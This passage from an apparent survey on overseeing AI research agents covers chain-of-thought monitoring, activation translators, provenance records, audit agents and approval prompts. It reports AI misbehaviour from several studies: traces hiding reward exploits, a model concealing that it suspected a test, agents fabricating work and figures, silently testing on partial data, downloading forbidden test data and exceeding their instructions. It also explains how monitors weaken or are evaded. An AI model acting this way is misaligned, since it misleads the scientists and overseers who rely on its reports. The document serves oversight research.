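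*Measuring Faithfulness* offers some earlier support. It replaced the trace with a row of full stops, which gave the model the same number of tokens, but accuracy did not improve as it did with a real trace. The content of the text therefore mattered, not just the extra computation. Models also produced less faithful reasoning on easier versions of addition tasks, which is consistent with the argument.

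The second premise is true of any model, but the amount of reasoning models can do without writing it down is growing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

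*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a more varied set of tasks. It measured task length by how long a person would need, and estimated that the length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a trace is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the tasks were nearly too easy for the model. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted only that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

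Much research takes longer than 40 minutes, so an agent still has to write down a good deal of it. But the argument applies only to errors that take a lot of reasoning to make. Testing 20 samples instead of 2,000, or dropping an inconvenient reading, takes almost no reasoning, so the fifth premise is the weakest for research. The premise is more plausible when applied to a long, complicated plan to deceive, which is one reason people worried about AI safety value traces more than a scientist looking for a careless mistake should.

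The third premise depends on the model's design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers several times. Such a model can take more consecutive steps before it writes.

### What could make traces less informative

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote that the chance to monitor models through their traces may be fragile. The paper's many authors came from research institutes and competing companies. They recommended using traces alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the traces.

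Training is the most obvious way that traces can become unfaithful. If a developer rewards a model for traces that graders approve of, the model may learn to write acceptable traces without changing the behaviour that the graders disliked. Mitchell and colleagues described the same feedback loop, but with approval from users rather than from the company's graders. Rewarding only the final answer avoids that incentive but doesn't make traces faithful. Young reports that when the Anthropic researchers' training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the traces mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

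A developer that never grades a trace may still make its models harder to monitor by improving them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities as proxies for monitorability, namely how much a model can do without a trace and how far it can control what its trace contains. Models could do more without a trace as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowering it is a central aim of the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase a model's control over its trace, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as it scales up.

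Traces may also become harder to read. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a suggestion by Levy and colleagues that a trace may be best regarded as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. On this view, only the model needs to be able to use the trace. Shorthand and fragments don't harm its performance, so training that rewards only correct answers doesn't discourage them. The same paper cites work by Boppana and colleagues on the opposite problem, "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Those later steps may be clear but have no effect on the answer.

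Some products replace the raw trace with a summary written by another model. Summaries are quicker to read, and developers have commercial reasons to keep the original private. But summarising can also remove important sentences. If 70% of traces mention a shortcut and summaries keep the mention 80% of the time, the reader sees it in only 56% of cases. A summariser designed to produce fluent prose is quite likely to cut the brief doubts and odd remarks that a supervisor most needs to see.

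Recent evidence points in the direction Korbak and colleagues feared. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight might degrade, drawing on 25 expert interviews. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from its own tests that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 notes one limit of these tests: recent models controlled their traces better when researchers instructed them to, but AISI had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

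OpenAI disclosed the problem with Astra, and AISI's independent review confirmed it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. It also notes that under the European Union's code of practice, this reporting takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office. Customers can use such reports to judge how far to rely on the traces, but reporting does not make the traces more informative.

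### People as readers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns traces read by language models. The monitor in *Monitoring Monitorability* was GPT-5 Thinking, and Young's judges were also language models. A model can read every word of every trace, which a person will not do.

In Young's experiment, the median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need between two and a half and twelve minutes to read the trace for a single multiple-choice question. Longer traces tend to be easier for a machine to monitor, but for a person the added reading time may outweigh what the extra length reveals. A scientist reviewing an 84-minute research run will skim the trace, search it for a keyword or ask for a summary.

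It is therefore still uncertain whether a trace helps that scientist find errors or merely persuades them to accept the answer. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies of agent logs, in which people often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A trace describes the process in much more detail than those logs, and it will usually support the answer because the same model wrote both. This seems likely to increase agreement more than error detection, as transparent displays did for the students choosing uninhabited vehicles.

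Unlike the graph in that experiment, which presented a finished calculation, a trace may include false starts, doubts and rejected options. A line such as "the download failed, so I will use the older file" gives a reader something specific to check. In the intervention chain, this line displays the problem, but somebody still has to find it among thousands of words.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. Three groups of reviewers would judge the same set of results, half of them wrong. One group would see the full trace, one a summary, and one neither, and the experimenters would count the wrong results each group rejected. The experiment should also include traces that contain a convincing argument for a wrong result but omit its real cause. Those traces are the most likely to do harm, and an average over all traces would hide that harm.

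### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach starts from the model's internal activity instead of the text it writes. At each point in a text, a language model represents its state as a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers do drive the output, so in principle they are a better basis for an indicator, but people cannot read them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short English description. The second tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals, which is possible only if the description carries information about the activation.

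Anthropic used the method to look for safety problems before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its reasoning traces. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the translator did better than those without it.

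A text description of an activation is still not a mode indicator, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. For example, if an activation represents a nurse asking about a dose, a description that mentions a doctor instead might still allow a fairly close reconstruction, and a reader could not tell which word was wrong. Like a reasoning trace, the description is plausible text written by a language model, though it at least has to contain enough information to reconstruct the activation.

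Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had become more concerned about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

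A translation may be most useful as a second opinion, because it can be wrong in ways a reader cannot see. If the trace gives a faulty sensor as the reason and the translated activity describes a search for a significant result, the supervisor can investigate that specific disagreement without having to trust either text. Translation requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies do not normally give their customers. Scientists who use open models have more options, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made translators for several popular ones.

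## Provenance: tracing an AI-produced result to its evidence

A scientist who doubts a number in an AI agent's paper wants to know which file the number came from, which program wrote that file, and which data the program read. She may not care how the model reasoned when it wrote the sentence. A provenance record lets her trace the number by linking it to its inputs, the steps that produced it, and whoever carried out those steps.

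In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems that scientists had proposed. The agents knew in advance that every number had to trace to an entry in their logs, but 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were that papers described work the agent never did, did not match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A single fault was enough to fail a paper, so this does not mean that most of the numbers were false. The judge was also a language model, GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's own papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing.

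### What a log, a citation and a rerun leave out

A log lists events in order but may not show how they are connected. Line 40 might record that a program wrote a results file, and line 900 that the agent wrote a paragraph, without recording that the paragraph relies on the file. The agent's own summary fills few of these gaps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A report has to omit some actions, since a typical session had 59 and a typical report made four claims, but a reader cannot tell from the report whether the omitted ones mattered.

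A citation points to a source outside the run, so it can support the statement that earlier classifiers reached 85% accuracy, but not a number that the agent computed itself. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni argue in *Paper Pilot* (2026) that such a number needs a link to the code, data and settings behind it.

If rerunning an analysis produces the same number, the number was not invented, but it may still be wrong because a rerun repeats any bug. Many systems do not even allow a rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

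### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for recording provenance called *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program.

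Seven core relations connect them. Suppose an AI agent tests an image classifier on 1,000 pictures and writes a paper that gives its accuracy as 87.4%. The provenance of that figure is a small graph:

| Relation | In the example | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | The test run used the pictures, the classifier and a scoring script | What went in |
| Generation | The test run generated a metrics file | Which step made the file |
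| Communication | The writing step used something the test run had generated | Which step depends on which |
| Derivation | The sentence with "87.4%" derives from the metrics file | Where to check the number |
| Association | The AI agent had a role in the test run and the writing | Who did each step |
| Attribution | The AI agent is the paper's author | Who produced the result |
| Delegation | The AI agent acted on behalf of a scientist | Who else is responsible |

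Derivation is the most useful of these relations and the hardest to record. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, software can automatically record every file an agent opens before it writes a paragraph, but if the agent opened ten metrics files, that record alone does not show which one the 87.4% came from.

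### Tracing a false figure

Suppose the reviewer suspects that 87.4% is wrong. She follows the graph back from the sentence to the metrics file, which lists 84.7%. The mistake therefore happened in the writing, probably because two digits were swapped.

If the file also showed 87.4%, she would go back another step and check what the test run used. She could confirm that the agent tested the right pictures, without opening them, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. If the pictures and the classifier were correct, she would read the scoring script.

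She can then follow the graph forwards to everything that relied on the false figure. If the best earlier classifier scored 85.0%, the new one is 0.3 points worse instead of 2.4 points better, and the paper's main claim no longer holds.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a case in which researchers gave an AI research system data with deliberately wrong labels, so that an honest test could be expected to score at most about 70%. One run reported 71.0%. The system had tested on only part of the data and did not disclose this in its paper. Checking the inputs in a provenance graph would have exposed this, because the graph would have shown that the test run used a different set of examples from the one supplied.

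A provenance graph can look correct even when the reported number is false. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half the connections in a small neural network and reported that it now used about 596 picojoules of energy. The agent's own results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the change. The agent had apparently halved the number in its report because it assumed that half the connections would need half the energy. A link from the report to the results file would have been correct, but someone would have had to compare the two values to find the error.

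### Adding AI agents to the graph

PROV already allowed an agent to be a program, but its core has no specific terms for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) is an extension that adds them. It records each tool use and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and generates a response. The graph links the model call to the tool use that relied on it, and through that tool use to whatever happened next.

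Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, a program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so an error in layer 2 can spread through a print with thousands of layers. A user can retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or trace a faulty choice back to the sensor data and forward to every later result it affected.

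Nobody measured whether engineers found faults sooner with this system, and the live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. One sample query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's recorded response, which may be no more faithful than any other reasoning trace.

The graph can also record responsibility too coarsely. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had a scientist and a team of AI agents run three sets of X-ray measurements. They then used the messages to reconstruct who proposed, decided and corrected what. Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant. Language models did most of the labelling behind these figures, and people labelled samples for comparison. A record that credits each step to a single agent would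 miss much of this history, including whether a person approved the step.

### Auditing claims instead of model calls

Most software for monitoring AI agents records model calls and tool calls, with their timing and nesting. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that calls are the wrong unit for an audit. Even a perfect record of their example, a run of about six hours with more than 800 recorded events, may not show which sentences in the resulting paper are claims, or which measurement each claim depends on. They propose making the artifact the basic unit and treating every scientific claim as an artifact in its own right.

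Each claim would have its own identifier and two records. An evidence binding identifies the supporting file, the location in that file and the value there. A verification record shows who or what compared the claim with that value, and the result. For the classifier, the binding would point to the row of the metrics file that contains 84.7, and the verification record would mark the claim of 87.4 as failed, a check that nobody made for the figure of 596 picojoules.

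The binding also fills a gap in PROV, whose core relations all concern production, influence or responsibility. None of them means "supports" or "contradicts". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from a step that only influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Yin and colleagues therefore keep derivation and evidence as separate links, although their records can still be exported to PROV.

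A reviewer could then list every claim in the final paper that has no evidence or has failed a check, and start with those. In the intervention chain, this would help most with noticing the problem. Nobody could quietly delete a failed claim, because entries can only be added to the record, and a correction leaves the old entry in place. Private data could be hidden, but the record would still show that something was there.

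Yin and colleagues propose this scheme but report no experiment. They say it is useful only if it reduces reviewers' work, and suggest comparing reviewers with and without it. They also leave open how finely to divide the work into artifacts. A program would probably have to pick the claims out of the text, and any claim it missed would not appear on the list of unsupported claims.

There is a little evidence that requiring agents to link statements to their sources changes what they write. When Jha and colleagues pressed two commercial language models to supply citations, the models fabricated up to 25% of them. Under rules that tied every statement to approved evidence, the same models fabricated none and marked the gaps instead. That test covered citations, which are easier to check than computed results.

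### DiscoveryAgent: checkpoints and steering

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026) describes a research agent that puts several of these ideas into practice. The agent works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. In each round, a "director" agent breaks the work into queries and sends each one to another agent, which might write code or search the literature.

After every query, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the results so far, the draft report and the settings, along with a human-readable version. Separately, a version-control program records every change to the code, data and figures, and labels it with the round and query. A reviewer can therefore see what information the agents had at any point and which files were on the disk.

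Between rounds, the system proposes several hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write her own, and the agents then work on the chosen hypothesis without further approval. An economist who used the system to study home insurance in Florida had to correct it repeatedly because it kept shifting from describing the data to making claims about causes.

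In predicting how mutations affect proteins, the version that a scientist steered reached a median correlation of 0.551 with the measurements, compared with 0.531 for the version that ran alone. The steered version also used a stronger model to write its code in most rounds, so it is hard to say how much the steering improved the results.

Before choosing, the scientist can question an audit agent, a separate language-model agent that reads the checkpoints, code and logs and answers questions such as which analysis a claim rests on. The normal version can only read these files. Another version can also run new analyses, which it saves in a separate folder.

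### Could the auditor find false claims?

Queen and colleagues first tested an auditor, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, without people involved. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars and had a language model falsify 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

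They scored the auditor by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor flagging claims in a report achieved an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.965 when it had access to the research record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

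The second score, 0.268, is lower than the F1 of 0.67 that the auditor would have earned by flagging all 50 claims (precision 0.5, recall 1). If the auditor made no false accusations, it flagged only about 4 of the 25 false claims. It may well have answered "uncertain" to many of the others, which is sensible without evidence but counts as a miss. The comparison therefore shows that the auditor needed the record, but not that it reasoned badly without one.

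Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems. One report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary only pointed to the file that held the true figure. Another report omitted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Both records contained what the auditors needed, so a complete record can be hard to use even for a machine that can search all of it.

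The test measures whether a claim agrees with the record, not whether it is true, so if an original claim was wrong because the experiment was flawed, the correct answer was still "supported". Half of the claims in the test were false, presumably far more than in most real reports, so a larger share of the auditor's flags would be false alarms in practice.

### Four reviewers against four

In the second experiment, Queen and colleagues tested human reviewers. They had a paper written about an early stage of the protein work and inserted 36 errors into it, after discarding candidate errors that were too easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight reviewers each had an hour with the paper and the code, and four of them also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

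| Average per reviewer | With audit agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 3.50 | 0.25 |

Unlike the Atlas study, this one counted errors, and the two groups differed widely. The four reviewers without the audit agent found one inserted error in total. Those with it found an average of 3.50 each, but still missed about nine-tenths of the errors on average.

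The comparison favours the audit agent because the reviewers without it had no checkpoints and were not allowed to use any AI tools. The advantage could come from the detailed record, the audit agent's design, or simply having a language model to search the code. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant would have helped to separate these explanations. In practice, few reviewers of AI-written research would work without one.

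With four people in each group, a few unusually good reviewers could also account for much of the difference. Even if every member of one group beat every member of the other, random allocation would produce such a split 1 time in 35. The researchers tested their own system, using errors that a language model had suggested. Of the 33 problems that the audit group reported, 19 matched no inserted error, and the published results do not show whether each was a real fault in the paper or a false alarm.

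### A leak traced to its round

The audit agents also found mistakes that nobody had planted. The most serious was in the protein work, where the system had to make predictions about test data it was not supposed to see. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round in which the download happened.

The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the websites that held the test data, isolated the system's files more strictly and restarted from round 6. Resuming from a checkpoint is also a way of taking over from the agent, and here the team used the record to work out how far back they had to go. They then used audits to confirm that later rounds had not accessed the test data, so the evidence that the repair worked comes from the same kind of tool that found the fault.

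In a study of immune cells, an audit found that the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. It had put every gene whose name begins with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined the conclusion of that round. In one respect, this is better evidence that audits are useful than the inserted errors are, because the report matched the record and the mistake was in the method. But these are selected successes, and nobody knows how many similar mistakes the audits missed.

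### One more machine to supervise

An audit agent is also automation, so someone has to notice when it fails. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms. If scientists cannot review everything a research agent does, a second agent with its own output might only give them more to review.

An audit agent can point to evidence that a person can check, so the person doesn't have to trust the agent's word that a claim is false. For example, if the agent reports that the paper says 87.4 but row 12 of a specific file says 84.7, a reviewer can confirm the mismatch in a minute. In one session of the human study, a reviewer doubted an error that the audit agent had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper. The agent then distinguished the two quantities involved and withdrew its objection.

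This helps a scientist confirm the errors that the agent reports, but not find the ones it misses. Suppose a paper makes 50 claims, five of them false, and the audit agent correctly flags four. The scientist can confirm those four quickly. The fifth is among the 46 claims that the agent passed, and checking ten of those at random gives her only a 22% chance of finding it. She also has less reason to check any of them if the agent is usually right.

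Several precautions would reduce this risk. An ordinary program can compare every number in a paper with its recorded source, leaving the audit agent the questions that need interpretation. The auditor can use a model from a different company, as Queen and colleagues' automated test did, though two models may still miss the same errors. Whoever runs the audit can plant a few errors to estimate how many the audit misses. Jha and colleagues would also give AI reviewers only an advisory role and have a person approve each claim. This would make clear who is responsible, but a tired person may approve whatever the auditor has passed.

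### When a computer checks the proof

Provenance may seem unnecessary when an AI agent writes a mathematical proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the reviewer hardly needs to know where it came from.

Much of the record becomes irrelevant when a verifier checks a formal proof. The reviewer does not have to read the proof or know which model found it, what the model's prompts were or whether its reasoning trace was faithful. Selective reporting does no harm, because an agent that tries ten thousand proofs and reports the only valid one has still proved the theorem. Ding and colleagues call formal proof the purest case of research with built-in verification. They conclude that a discovery is trustworthy precisely when a verifier, and not the model's own judgement, determines what counts.

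A proof checker verifies only that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, not that the statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If whoever writes the formal version forgets the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker would correctly accept an agent's one-line "disproof" of the theorem. If they write n = 4 instead of n > 2, the agent will prove only a case that Fermat proved himself.

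A mathematician would spot either mistake in such a famous theorem. In current research, the mistake is more likely to be in a definition several layers down, where one wrong condition can make the theorem trivially true. An agent that writes its own formal statement could also write an easier version without anyone intending it, particularly if its training rewarded any proof that the program accepted.

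The link in the provenance graph between the sentence in the paper and the formal statement therefore still needs human judgement. Checking this link is far less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its new definitions may take up a page while the proof runs to thousands of lines. Definitions from a widely used library are safer than ones the agent wrote for this proof. Software can do some of the other checks, such as listing the axioms the proof assumes, finding any gaps the author has marked to fill in later, and using a hash to confirm that the statement has not changed since a mathematician approved it.

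A second mathematician could also write a formal version from the English sentence without seeing the first version, and the agent could then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This would catch a slip that only one of them made, but not a misunderstanding they share.

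## Handing control back: timing, consent and reversibility

Handover is the transfer of control between automation and a person, in either direction. It covers at least four acts, and a system can make one easy and another impossible. A person can stop the automation, correct its instructions and let it carry on, take over the rest of the task by hand, or undo a mistake by restoring things to how they were before it.

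Suppose an AI agent emails 400 volunteers the wrong date for an experiment, sending five messages a second. The scientist's screen shows every message as it goes out. She spots the mistake after 10 seconds and takes another 20 to find the stop button, by which time 150 people have the wrong date. If she had needed 80 seconds in all, all 400 would have received it, however clear the display was.

Stopping the agent after 150 emails leaves 250 people without a message. The scientist can correct the date and restart the agent, if it accepts changes midway. She can also write to them herself, if she can use the mailing program and tell who has already received a message. She can't undo the first 150 emails and can only send those people an apology.

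### Regaining the wheel and regaining understanding

A car that drives itself part of the time gives its driver even less time to respond. When the car is about to reach the limit of what it can handle, it warns the driver, who then has to take over. Takeover time usually runs from the warning to the driver's first braking or steering. Takeover quality covers how well she then drives, for example how hard she brakes and how close she comes to other cars. A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly, because she can grab the wheel before she knows what is happening.

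Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) warns its driver seven seconds before it reaches a blocked lane. She has her hands on the wheel after two seconds, but it takes her until the sixth second to find out whether the next lane is free. Unless she steers without knowing, she has one second, or 30 metres, in which to change lanes. A ten-second warning would leave her four seconds, but only one if she had been reading her phone and needed three more seconds to understand the traffic.

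A slow takeover can be better than a fast one if the driver uses the extra time to look around. Braking is safer than steering for a driver who does not yet understand the situation, unless another car is close behind. Seppelt and Lee tested a cruise-control display that continuously showed how near the system was to its braking limit, so drivers understood some of the situation before they needed to act. Such a display also helps when the car gives no warning, since a car can warn only of limits it detects.

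### An experiment on consent with Army aviators

Who or what decides on a handover may matter as much as the warning time. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing buttons when lights came on, retuning radios when they heard their callsign, holding a drifting circle on a target and pumping fuel between tanks.

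Software could take over any of the four tasks and did them about as well as a novice, or slightly better. It used a model to estimate how much mental work the current mix of tasks required. It aimed to take a task away from the aviator when the estimate was too high and give one back when it was too low. These were routine handovers of single tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about emergencies.

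Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handover and display. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software made the change and the aviator could not override it. The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the thresholds for acting on it and some control over the software's decisions. The opaque display had only the switches.

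Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparent displays raised workload, that voluntary handover preserved comprehension and trust, and that opaque displays with voluntary handover worked best overall. They recommended that combination as the default for Army cockpits, with transparency mainly for training or on request. Their published averages only partly support these conclusions.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
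|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score on the radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

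The result for voluntary handover is credible. The aviators answered questions about their awareness while the simulator was frozen. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover, and scores on the radio task were also much higher with voluntary handover. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people keep more awareness when they keep more control. However, the aviators' perception was slightly worse with voluntary handover. Some of the comprehension gain may also come from memory, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for someone who worked the switches.

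The workload result is less well supported. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with either display. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between displays, and both averages were better with the transparent one. The transparent display also has a much higher average for projection, although according to the written conclusions the opaque display did better. The table may have the transparent and opaque labels swapped, but swapping them back would make the comprehension averages contradict the conclusions, so a labeling error alone does not explain the mismatch.

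Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots. The idea is still plausible, because an extra panel competes for attention with four other tasks, and knowing the software's workload threshold does not help anyone press a button when a light comes on. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, whose results favoured transparency, students made one decision at a time, and the extra information was about that decision. An explanation could easily help in that setting and hinder in the Army one. The Army experiment also did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's errors.

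### Plans that a person can edit

An AI agent usually gets consent by proposing something and waiting for approval. Some tools have the user approve a whole plan before the work begins. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a scientist and an agent share a plan for a research task, such as surveying the papers on a question.

The agent proposes a list of steps. The scientist can edit, add or delete steps and assign each one to herself or to the agent. She can then run the whole plan or one step at a time, as programmers do in a computational notebook. She can delete irrelevant papers from a search before the next step uses them. If she changes a step substantially, the agent rewrites the later steps to fit.

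Sixteen researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one in Cocoa and one in a chat window with the same underlying agent. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. In Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session changing the agent's outputs or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in the chat. They spent 34% of the session just reading outputs in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat.

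Cocoa made correction easier, and participants corrected more. They changed 28 of the 86 steps they completed and left most of the rest as the agent had proposed. But they found the results no more useful than those from the chat, and Feng and colleagues did not count how many errors participants caught.

Most participants gave every step to the agent, including steps the plan had assigned to them, and one said there wasn't time to do otherwise. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out what was new about an idea. People seem to need enough time to take work back, as well as a control that lets them do it.

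### Asking before an action

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, also lets people edit the plan, and adds approval for individual actions (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its agent browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user can pause the agent at any time and take over its browser, for instance to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand the browser back.

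Developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible, but it must get approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because a click could open a menu or pay for a pizza, so a separate language model checks whether each click needs approval.

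To measure what human help could add, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 test questions. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer on 18%, when the agent had none. Because the simulated user always paid attention and had the solution, the experiment shows how valuable good help is but not how often people will give it.

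Twelve real people then used the system for three tasks at once. Several noticed mistakes but didn't correct them. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another realised that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In both cases the person could see the problem from the display but decided that fixing it wasn't worth the trouble, which may be sensible for recipes.

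Half of the participants thought the agent did not need to ask before adding something to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, so they could correct the agent without stopping it. Four also wanted to change a completed step and rerun the work from there, because they often noticed an error some time after it happened.

### The habit of approving

An approval prompt shows the proposed action and makes the agent wait until the person responds, so its design secures the first and last links of the intervention chain. The links in between can still fail, because the person has to read the prompt, understand it and recognize when something is wrong.

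Usage figures suggest that asking users for permission often fails as a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own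 projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

The same article introduces auto mode, which replaces the prompts with a classifier, a second language model that checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

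Anthropic sells the agent and was justifying a new default, so an independent test would be welcome. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more guarded and reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

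Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction as the test, but it is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

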